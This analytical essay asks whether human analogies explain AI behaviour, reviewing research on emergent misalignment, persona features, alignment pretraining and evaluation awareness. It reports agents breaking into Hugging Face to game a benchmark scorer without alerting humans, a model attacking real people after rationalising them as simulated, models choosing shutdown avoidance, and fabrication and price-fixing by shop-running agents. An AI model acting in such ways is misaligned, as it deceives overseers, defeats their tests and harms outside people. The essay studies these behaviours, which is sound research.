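Comparing a trained AI system with people can show how they are alike, but not why. To find out why, researchers can train copies of the same network in different ways and compare how they behave. Features the copies share, including any resemblance to a brain, cannot explain differences in their behavior. If a human-like habit appears in a copy trained on one set of examples but not in a copy trained on another, the examples caused that difference.

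The network's design may still be necessary for human-like behaviour, in the way that a lens is necessary for a photograph but doesn't determine whether it shows a dog or a cat. These experiments therefore test whether resemblance to the brain is enough to produce human-like behaviour, not whether it helps.

### Learning Go and chess with and without people

In 2017, DeepMind compared two ways of training a network to play the board game Go (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*). AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on games between people.

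Given a position, both networks produce a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, which consists mainly of

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

Here z is the actual result (1 for a win and −1 for a loss), v is the forecast, p is the probability the network gave to a move, and π is the probability it was trained to give. For AlphaGo Zero, π came from a search that ran 1,600 simulations before each move. For the other network, π was 1 for the move a person had played and 0 for every other move. The team also gave the forecast less weight when training the other network, but the main difference was that it learned to match human moves rather than the results of a search.

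The human-trained network predicted 54.3 per cent of the moves in a collection of professional games, while AlphaGo Zero predicted 49.0 per cent. Yet AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within 24 hours. After three days it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

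The gap in predicting moves is smaller than one might expect. A Go board has 361 points, so a random guess would almost never match a professional's move, but a network that had never seen a human game matched about half of professionals' moves. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences, then came to prefer variations that professionals did not know. It was late to learn ladders, a kind of capturing sequence that people learn early. Much of its likeness to people must have come from the game itself, because the same moves are good for any player. A larger version, trained for 40 days, was stronger and matched professionals slightly more often (51.3 per cent).

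Chess allows a harder test, because researchers have millions of games by weak players, whose mistakes the game does not force on anyone. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared three kinds of program on games from the website Lichess:

| Program | Where its play comes from | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Search, with rules that experts wrote for judging positions | 33–41% |
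| Leela | Self-play, as in AlphaGo Zero | Up to 46% |
| Maia | Games between people | 46–53% |

Stockfish and Leela can play chess far better than the people whose moves they were used to predict. Limiting how far ahead Stockfish looked made it weaker but did not make its play more human. Of the Stockfish versions tested, the one that looked furthest ahead best predicted the moves of even fairly weak players. A system can therefore play at a human level without making the mistakes humans make.

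The comparison between Leela and Maia isolates the effect of training less well than the one in Go. Leaving out search improved Maia's predictions by 5 to 10 percentage points, and showing it each player's previous six moves added about 3. Together these changes could account for the whole gap between the best versions of the two programs. The nine Maia networks are better evidence that training games affect which people a network resembles, because they differ only in the skill of the players they learned from. The network trained on players rated around 1900 predicted 52.9 per cent of such players' moves, but only 46 per cent of the moves of players rated around 1100. The network trained on those weaker players predicted 50.8 per cent of the moves of players close to their level.

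Language models can learn to play chess like humans without special chess training. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) notes that GPT-3.5 reliably produces human-like moves when it continues a written record of a game, although OpenAI is not known to have trained it for chess. The text that such models learn to predict includes records of human games.

### The persona selection model

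Marks and colleagues extend this idea from chess moves to character. Under their persona selection model, published in February 2026, post-training refines one of the many characters a network learned to simulate in pre-training, and users mostly interact with this character, the Assistant. They say the idea is not new and that they aimed to name it and collect the evidence.

The theory is useful because it predicts how training changes the Assistant. Each training example pairs a prompt with a response. According to the theory, training on that example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt.

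Suppose, for example, that a user asks for ordinary code, and the response contains a security hole that the user did not request and is not told about. The network has given each of three characters some probability of being the Assistant. Bayes' theorem multiplies each probability by the chance that the character would write such code, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing the flawed code | Probability after |
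|---|---|---|---|
| Careful helper | 97% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Careless programmer | 2% | 20% | 40% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 50% | 50% |

A saboteur is also likely to behave badly in conversations unrelated to code, so the theory predicts that training on the code will cause wider misbehaviour. If the user had asked for a security hole, perhaps for a lesson, all three characters would probably have supplied one, so the probability of each character would hardly have changed.

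Marks and colleagues think the calculation is roughly right, but they do not think that training only updates such probabilities. Post-trained networks contain some internal features that the pre-trained versions lack, although these made up less than 1 per cent of the features in one study.

According to the theory, human analogies suit the Assistant but not the network that produces it. A reader can predict what a jealous character in a novel will do by thinking about jealous people, but this would be a poor way to predict how the printing press works. The network must keep track of the Assistant's beliefs and goals to write its lines, and it learned to do this from text about people, but the network itself may have no beliefs or goals like ours.

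The network's training on human text therefore provides what Hesse and Norton asked of an analogy, a reason why something true of the source should also be true of the target. This reason supports only predictions about behaviour that comes from a character.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result much like the one in the invented example. They trained GPT-4o to answer Python coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. Afterwards it sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied when asked factual questions, although the training examples contained none of this. They called this emergent misalignment. As a control, they trained other copies on secure code for the same requests, and those copies did not become broadly misaligned.

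In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four models and the original data. They asked each version eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better behaviour.

| Model | Before this training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
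| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models, so some of their decline came from further training of any kind. But training on insecure code lowered the scores of all four models much more. The three versions of each model share a design, so any resemblance to the brain is the same in all three.

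Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also looked for the characters inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after such training and found several patterns associated with misaligned characters. One "toxic persona" pattern controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. According to Marks and colleagues, strengthening this pattern made the model behave worse and weakening it made the model behave better. They also report that the pattern is active when the network processes quotations from morally questionable characters. This is good evidence for the theory, because it connects the new behaviour to something the network had learned from text about people. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

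### When the user asks for insecure code

Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code, but with the user explicitly asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models did not become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues explain this by comparing the model to a child, who learns to be a bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in a school play.

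Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general technique. During training, they added an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to examples of insecure code, then removed it for testing. The models misbehaved much less than models trained without the instruction. The instruction's meaning mattered, since one that mentioned errors in the code worked, while a similarly worded one that mentioned only writing code did not.

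Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad response less surprising, so training changes the network's general behaviour less. This explanation does not depend on characters. In a simpler experiment, they trained a model on Spanish answers written in capitals. When they added an instruction to speak Spanish during training, the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. This result seems to have little to do with character. A more general fact about learning might explain both results, so the technique's success is weaker evidence for the persona theory than it first appears.

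Having the user ask for the insecure code does not remove the problem completely either. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the version with legitimate requests. Its rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the standard questions. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, by mentioning a class and legitimate purposes, the average rate rose to 7.1 per cent. Models trained on secure code stayed close to zero in both cases. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, at 0.3 per cent.

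Other kinds of training also hid the misbehaviour without removing it. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent helpful conversation gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, but this rose to 25 per cent when it had to write its answer as a Python string. Another version was trained on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing poison. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

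Dubiński and colleagues take this as evidence that models learn "conditional personas", which appear only in certain contexts. That description keeps the idea of characters but makes human analogies less useful. People behave differently at work and at home, but they don't become malicious because of the format of an answer. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Some of the resulting models later called themselves Hitler even when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character, though the effect varied greatly between training runs. A person who understood the second instruction would not respond to it as if it were the first.

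A different complication, found by Costa and Vicente, is that extra training on code, especially insecure code, made GPT-4o's answers about morality more extreme and less consistent. They asked each version of their models to play 100 characters and answer a morality questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, repeating every question ten times. GPT-4o chose one of the two extremes 19 per cent of the time before the extra training, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Its repeated answers differed by at least four points in 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question after insecure code, compared with two after secure code and none before the extra training.

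After training on insecure code, GPT-4o showed no clear loss on a test of general knowledge and made no mistakes on a simple task that required the same kind of short answer, so it had not simply become worse at everything. Costa and Vicente conclude that the training partly damaged the network's ability to portray distinct characters, in addition to any change in which character it portrayed. If they are right, we can predict only part of the result by asking what sort of person would write insecure code, because a damaged simulation of a person need not act like any person.

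### Stories about AI in the training text

The characters in a model's training text include AIs as well as people. If models learn how an AI behaves from those examples, changing the examples should change the model. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four versions of a model with 6.9 billion adjustable values. The first learned from ordinary text, and the second from text with most of the discussion of AI removed. For the third, they added artificial documents about AIs behaving well in high-stakes situations, and for the fourth, documents about AIs behaving badly in such situations. The added documents made up about 1 per cent of the text and included imitation news articles, research papers and science fiction.

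They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, for example, it could make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The bad option always offered something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose it before post-training:

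| Training text | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good AI had a large effect. It was just as strong on questions for which the team had generated no documents as on those in the first column, for which they had generated nearly 3,000 of each kind per question. This suggests that the effect was not just a result of teaching to the test. It also persisted after post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about good AI chose the bad option 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text.

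The evidence about bad AI is much weaker. A model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time, so a rise from 45 to 51 per cent could partly reflect confusion. There was no rise on the other situations. After post-training, the model trained throughout on text about bad AI did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Marks and colleagues oversimplify when they cite the study as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, although Tice and colleagues did find lasting harm in some versions given such documents later in training.

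This experiment is directly relevant to predictions that AI will want to survive. All four models had the same design, but changing a small part of their training text greatly changed how often they chose options such as avoiding shutdown, so the design alone did not determine the choice. However, the models were small and only had to pick one of two answers. Hinton's argument is about agents capable enough to work out that they need to survive to finish a task, and the study did not test any such agents.

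The result also complicates the human analogy. If an assistant resists shutdown because it has read about AIs that do, its behaviour comes from what people have written, not from how they behave. Asking what a fictional robot would do might then predict the assistant's behaviour better than asking what a person would do. Marks and colleagues accept this and recommend adding better AI role models to the training text.

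### Mistakes that people would not make

A theory that predicts human-like behaviour must also explain behaviour that is not human-like, such as when language models answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply by comparing the assistant to a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right temperature, or may have written the sentence for a purpose unrelated to the character, such as sending readers a coded message. Only the third explanation would count against their theory, and they think the assistant's odd mistakes are usually of the first two kinds. On this view, the assistant's intentions are human-like, but the network cannot always portray them.

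This reply is reasonable, but it could make the theory impossible to test. If human-like behaviour supports the theory and any other behaviour is blamed on the network's limitations, no behaviour could count against it. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure those limitations separately. For example, they could ask the network to continue a page from a mathematics textbook that compares 9.11 with 9.9. If it gets the answer right there but wrong when it speaks as the Assistant, lack of ability cannot explain the error.

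One of their examples comes close to such a test. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 first reasoned that this was correct. It then answered that it was incorrect, contradicted itself again and apologised. Its reasoning contained the right answer, so it did not lack the knowledge. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network had conflicting beliefs about the Assistant, expecting it both to say "no" to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions and to be knowledgeable. They compare the network to an actor who has received inconsistent directions. This explanation may be right, but it would fit almost any contradiction.

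The theory is easier to test on how training generalises. It can explain why a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as someone in the nineteenth century might. Training on insecure code is a less clear case, because most people who write such code are careless rather than malicious. The models became cruel, but a critic could say that the theory would also have explained it if they had become sloppy.

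The invented example with three characters helps to answer this criticism. If the careless programmer starts at 10 per cent instead of 2, and the careful helper at 89, one piece of flawed code raises the saboteur's probability from 1 to 19 per cent, not to 50. The size of the effect depends on assumed probabilities that nobody has measured. But the saboteur's probability must rise as long as saboteurs are more likely than the average character to write such code. If insecure code had made models kinder than secure code did, that result would have counted against the theory.

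Tan and colleagues trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models became somewhat misaligned. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect. A defender of the theory can explain the result by saying that people with such unpopular tastes are more often provocative, but many people would have expected them to be harmless eccentrics. Researchers could make the test stricter by asking a group of people what else they would expect from someone with these tastes, and publishing the answers before training the model.

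### Whether reinforcement learning leaves the character behind

The most serious objection to the persona theory concerns future training. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards any behavior that achieves the goal. Critics argue that with enough of it, a model will develop strategies that no character in its training text used, and predictions based on human characters will fail. AlphaGo Zero shows that a network can become very good at pursuing a goal without imitating people.

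Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that language models are different. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities the network already has. The evidence they cite for this is mixed. One study found that models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pre-training text, while another found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. Second, a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals has little need to learn how to pursue goals from scratch. They compare this to how evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals.

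That comparison can also support the critics. A bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same bones but do very different things. Reinforcement learning could likewise start from the Assistant and gradually reshape it into something that resembles no person, without building a new source of goals. Human analogies might then stop working even though training had reused the persona.

Marks and colleagues also describe how a network could mislead people even though none of its characters lies. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to portray a dishonest Alice, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth, so someone who examined only the characters would find no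 lie, but the user would still be misled about what the network knows.

Some evidence suggests that post-training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a *user* was about to flip a coin. Heads meant Claude would get a task it tends to prefer, and tails meant a request for help poisoning a city's water. Claude continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over many versions of the test, the pre-trained network typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Marks and colleagues do not think the result shows whether the network acquired preferences of its own or the Assistant's preferences carried over to the other characters it writes.

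They think their theory could plausibly remain as useful as it has been or become much less useful. They expect that much more post-training will give networks more opportunity to develop goals outside any persona. But their impression, which is not based on measurement, is that the theory did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training.

The available measurements do not resolve the dispute. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning as well as by training on examples, so reinforcement learning does not prevent a narrow lesson from spreading to other behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to the conditions of reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on its own answers to trivia questions, which it had been instructed to answer falsely. With that instruction present, it later gave misaligned answers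 to other questions 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent when it had learned from another model's answers. But this experiment still used a fixed set of examples, as did those of Costa and Vicente and of Tice and colleagues, so none of these 2026 experiments shows what happens to a persona under heavy reinforcement learning.

A more direct experiment would save copies of one language model at intervals during reinforcement learning and give each copy the same psychological tests. Other copies would receive a similar amount of further training on human conversations, to separate the effect of reward from the effect of training in general. If the critics are right, the copies trained by reinforcement learning should become steadily less human-like than the others. Tasks with no correct answer, such as choosing which potions to brew in the alchemy game, would be better tests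 than tasks in which people and machines can both find the best move. AlphaGo Zero, for example, matched half of professionals' moves without learning from people.

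## What AI agents have done in tests and in use

Developers greatly increased post-training in 2025, so the agents of 2026 give some idea of how it affects a model's character, though less clearly than an experiment would. When an agent acts as a person might, it may be imitating motives from human text, repeating a habit that earned reward in training, or taking a step that would help with almost any goal, as in Hinton's argument about survival. Human behavior is a good guide to what the agent will do next mainly in the first case.

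| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Motives imitated from text | Feelings and claims that suit a person or a fictional AI, even if they are false or get in the way | Behaviour unlike that of any character in the text |
| Habits from reward | Pursuit of whatever training scored, even against the user's wishes, and little concern for anything else | Costly behaviour that no score would favour |
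| Steps useful for almost any goal | Gathering information, access and money, and staying in operation, but only while these help | Passing up such steps when they would help |

More than one explanation can apply to the same agent, so a case helps us choose between them only if they predict different behavior. Suppose an agent has an impossible task. If it imitates people, it might complain or despair. If it has learned habits from reward, it should look for another way to get the score. If it takes whatever steps are useful for its goal, it should seek information and access, and accept being switched off if that would help.

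### Human-seeming expression

When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that "our ancestors" evolved to seek it out. Marks and colleagues cite this as a sign that the Assistant draws on human characters. This is weak evidence, because people wrote nearly all the text about sugar cravings that the model was trained on, and it could repeat their phrase without portraying itself as human. A stronger example from Marks and colleagues is OpenAI's o3, which sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes while using the machine by hand.

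Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the best-documented case, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. On 31 March 2025 the model invented a conversation with a fictitious employee of a supplier, and responded irritably when a real employee pointed this out. It then claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the Simpsons in the cartoon. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after it noted that the date was April Fool's Day and invented a meeting in which security staff had explained everything as a joke.

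Imitation is the most plausible explanation. Claude had been told that it was a digital agent, so nobody had asked it to play a person, and claiming to own a blazer did not help with its task of selling snacks. The address came from fiction. Claude's instructions also described it as owning a vending machine and having a "home office", details that would describe a human in most of its training text. But Anthropic does not know what set off the episode.

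The same agent also failed in a way that looks more like a habit learned from reward. It had instructions to make a profit, but customers talked it into giving them discount codes and a free tungsten cube. Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, although money is useful for almost any goal. It may have lacked the ability to do better. When researchers later asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise profits in a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, according to Marks and colleagues.

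Gemini's panic while playing Pokémon also fits imitation of people better than training by reward, since Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 links the panic with worse play. Marks and colleagues add that Gemini models sometimes express extreme distress over difficult coding tasks. It is hard to see how rewarding working code would encourage this, whereas people who are stuck often write about how bad they feel. The panic may not have caused the worse play in Pokémon, because being stuck could cause both. Researchers could test this by suppressing the panicked language and checking whether the play improves.

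Some of the characters that models imitate are not people. Researchers once wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, including words about not revealing a secret goal, and Claude continued that the goal was making paperclips. Someone reasoning from what people secretly want would not have predicted this answer. Making paperclips is a stock example from stories about AI taking over the world, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded this goal.

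### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Investigators from the evaluator METR went to OpenAI and read the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of one internal research model.

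By one estimate, 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve in the way the instructions require. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers.

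The Decoder had reported in July that the agents broke in to steal solutions. METR concluded in August that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, in order to trick it. It had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several:

- information about the scorer, or access to it: 97
- solutions or records of earlier attempts: 89
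- shared infrastructure or passwords: 66
- helping other agents: 21

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions for about 30 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol produced these labels, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were also GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

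The agents' motive was like that of a student who has the answers to an exam but must show working, and so searches the teacher's office for the marking scheme. The agents also made excuses a student might make. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

In other ways the agents were unlike students. Students who cheat want marks for what marks bring, such as a degree, and worry about the teacher finding out. The agents had no degree to gain, and METR found that they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Those that aimed to falsify the record of their actions were trying to fool the scorer. Yet they discussed the cheating openly in their reasoning, seemingly unconcerned that the scorer might read that too. A student would be unlikely to write down a plan to cheat where the examiner could see it. METR suggests,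 but is not sure, that the agents may have learned that scorers ignore their reasoning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it.

The reward explanation predicts that agents will care about whatever gets scored and ignore the rest. In November 2025 Karpathy predicted that reinforcement learning on sets of problems would produce models that guess at the task to collect its rewards. He was close but not exactly right, since these agents knew the task and guessed at the grading instead. He made this prediction eight months in advance by considering how developers train models, without comparing them to students.

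The agents also took steps that are useful for many goals, such as collecting passwords. That usefulness explains their methods, but not why they wanted a passing score more than they wanted to respect the limits of the task. An agent that mainly wanted to do what its users intended could have reported that the task was impossible. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans to what the others were doing, and none did.

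The incident is also evidence about how agents treat their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task or end their run, to help the others learn about the scorer. One still had a very large computing budget left when the others asked it to finish early. It agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." We would not expect this from an agent that dreaded death as humans do, but an agent that values staying in operation only as a means to other goals might well do it. However, many of the volunteers had little budget left or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they gave up less than it seems. The end of one run may also mean little to a model with hundreds of other copies running.

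Why the agents helped one another is less clear. They often wrote of helping their "peers", as loyal colleagues might, which suggests they were imitating people. But a researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so rewards during training could also explain the behavior.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

METR inferred the agents' motives largely from what they wrote while working. A model's stated reasons may not be the causes of what it does, and a second incident that July let researchers check this. During a test of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, after writing that they were simulated.

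If this belief caused the attack, evidence that the people were real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a harmless simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include signs that its target was a real person outside the test. After about four edits, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm real people and was not allowed. But even after 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

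So the stated belief probably did not cause the attack. Mythos 5 also gave poor arguments for that belief. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was an AI, although people use such assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model reasons its way to the conclusion that its plan is acceptable.

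People make excuses too, but that does not show why the model does. It may have learned to make excuses from human text, or training may have rewarded reasoning that ended with it continuing its task. Six of the seven models in the experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do harm. What a model says in an interview can therefore be a poor guide to how it acts, as is sometimes true of people.

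### Suspicion of being tested

Mythos 5 used the idea of a simulation as an excuse for attacking. Models can also suspect that someone is testing whether they behave well, which tends to restrain them. Järviniemi and colleagues think such suspicion may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models in their experiment.

Recent models often act on this suspicion in tests. In November 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, which searched the model's internal activity for signs that suspicion had shaped a substantive choice. The audit found such signs in 43 per cent of the transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, these figures do not show whether the suspicion made the models behave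 better or worse, or by how much.

The effect matters because a test is supposed to predict ordinary use. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 5 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 35 per cent when it does not. If it is suspicious in 90 per cent of test runs, the testers will see a rate of

0.90 × 5 + 0.10 × 35 = 8 per cent

If it is suspicious in only 10 per cent of ordinary tasks, its users will get

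0.10 × 5 + 0.90 × 35 = 32 per cent

A model that took shortcuts 8 per cent of the time everywhere would look the same to the testers. Developers could tell the two apart by monitoring them in ordinary use, but UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task designed to tempt models into a shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, took the shortcut 34 per cent of the time. This fell to 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for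 Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also avoided most of the other traps in the same group's benchmark, but it exploited flaws in an ordinary programming test that was not designed as a trap.

Even if a model often suspects during tests that it is being tested, it may not be able to tell tests from ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even when working for real users. A model that always suspected a test might behave as well in ordinary use as in tests, at least until it stopped suspecting one.

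All three explanations predict that an agent will behave better when it suspects it is being tested. People behave better when watched, reward in training comes from a scorer, and an agent with almost any goal would benefit from passing its developers' tests. Seeing better behaviour therefore does little to show which explanation is right, and the agent's suspicion makes other tests less useful for telling them apart.

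### Which incidents people hear about

People publish incidents because they are striking, so ordinary behavior is underreported. The blazer episode lasted two days of the month the agent spent running a shop, and Anthropic warns against predicting an economy full of confused agents from this one example. The Hugging Face records are also selective, because METR studied agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Most of the others may never have found the board, so their absence from the attack is not evidence of restraint.

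The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated to find the motives behind them and how training produced those motives. Complete logs would show how often agents misbehave, but researchers would still lack a control group. To test the reward explanation, they would need to give the same tasks to versions of the model trained with less reinforcement learning. Testing the comparison with students would require giving people impossible tasks and a way to conspire. METR could not run either test, and its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

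The 700 agents provide less evidence than 700 independent agents would, because nearly all were copies of one model and they were encouraging one another. If their choices had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much evidence as two independent agents, by the formula used earlier for related species.
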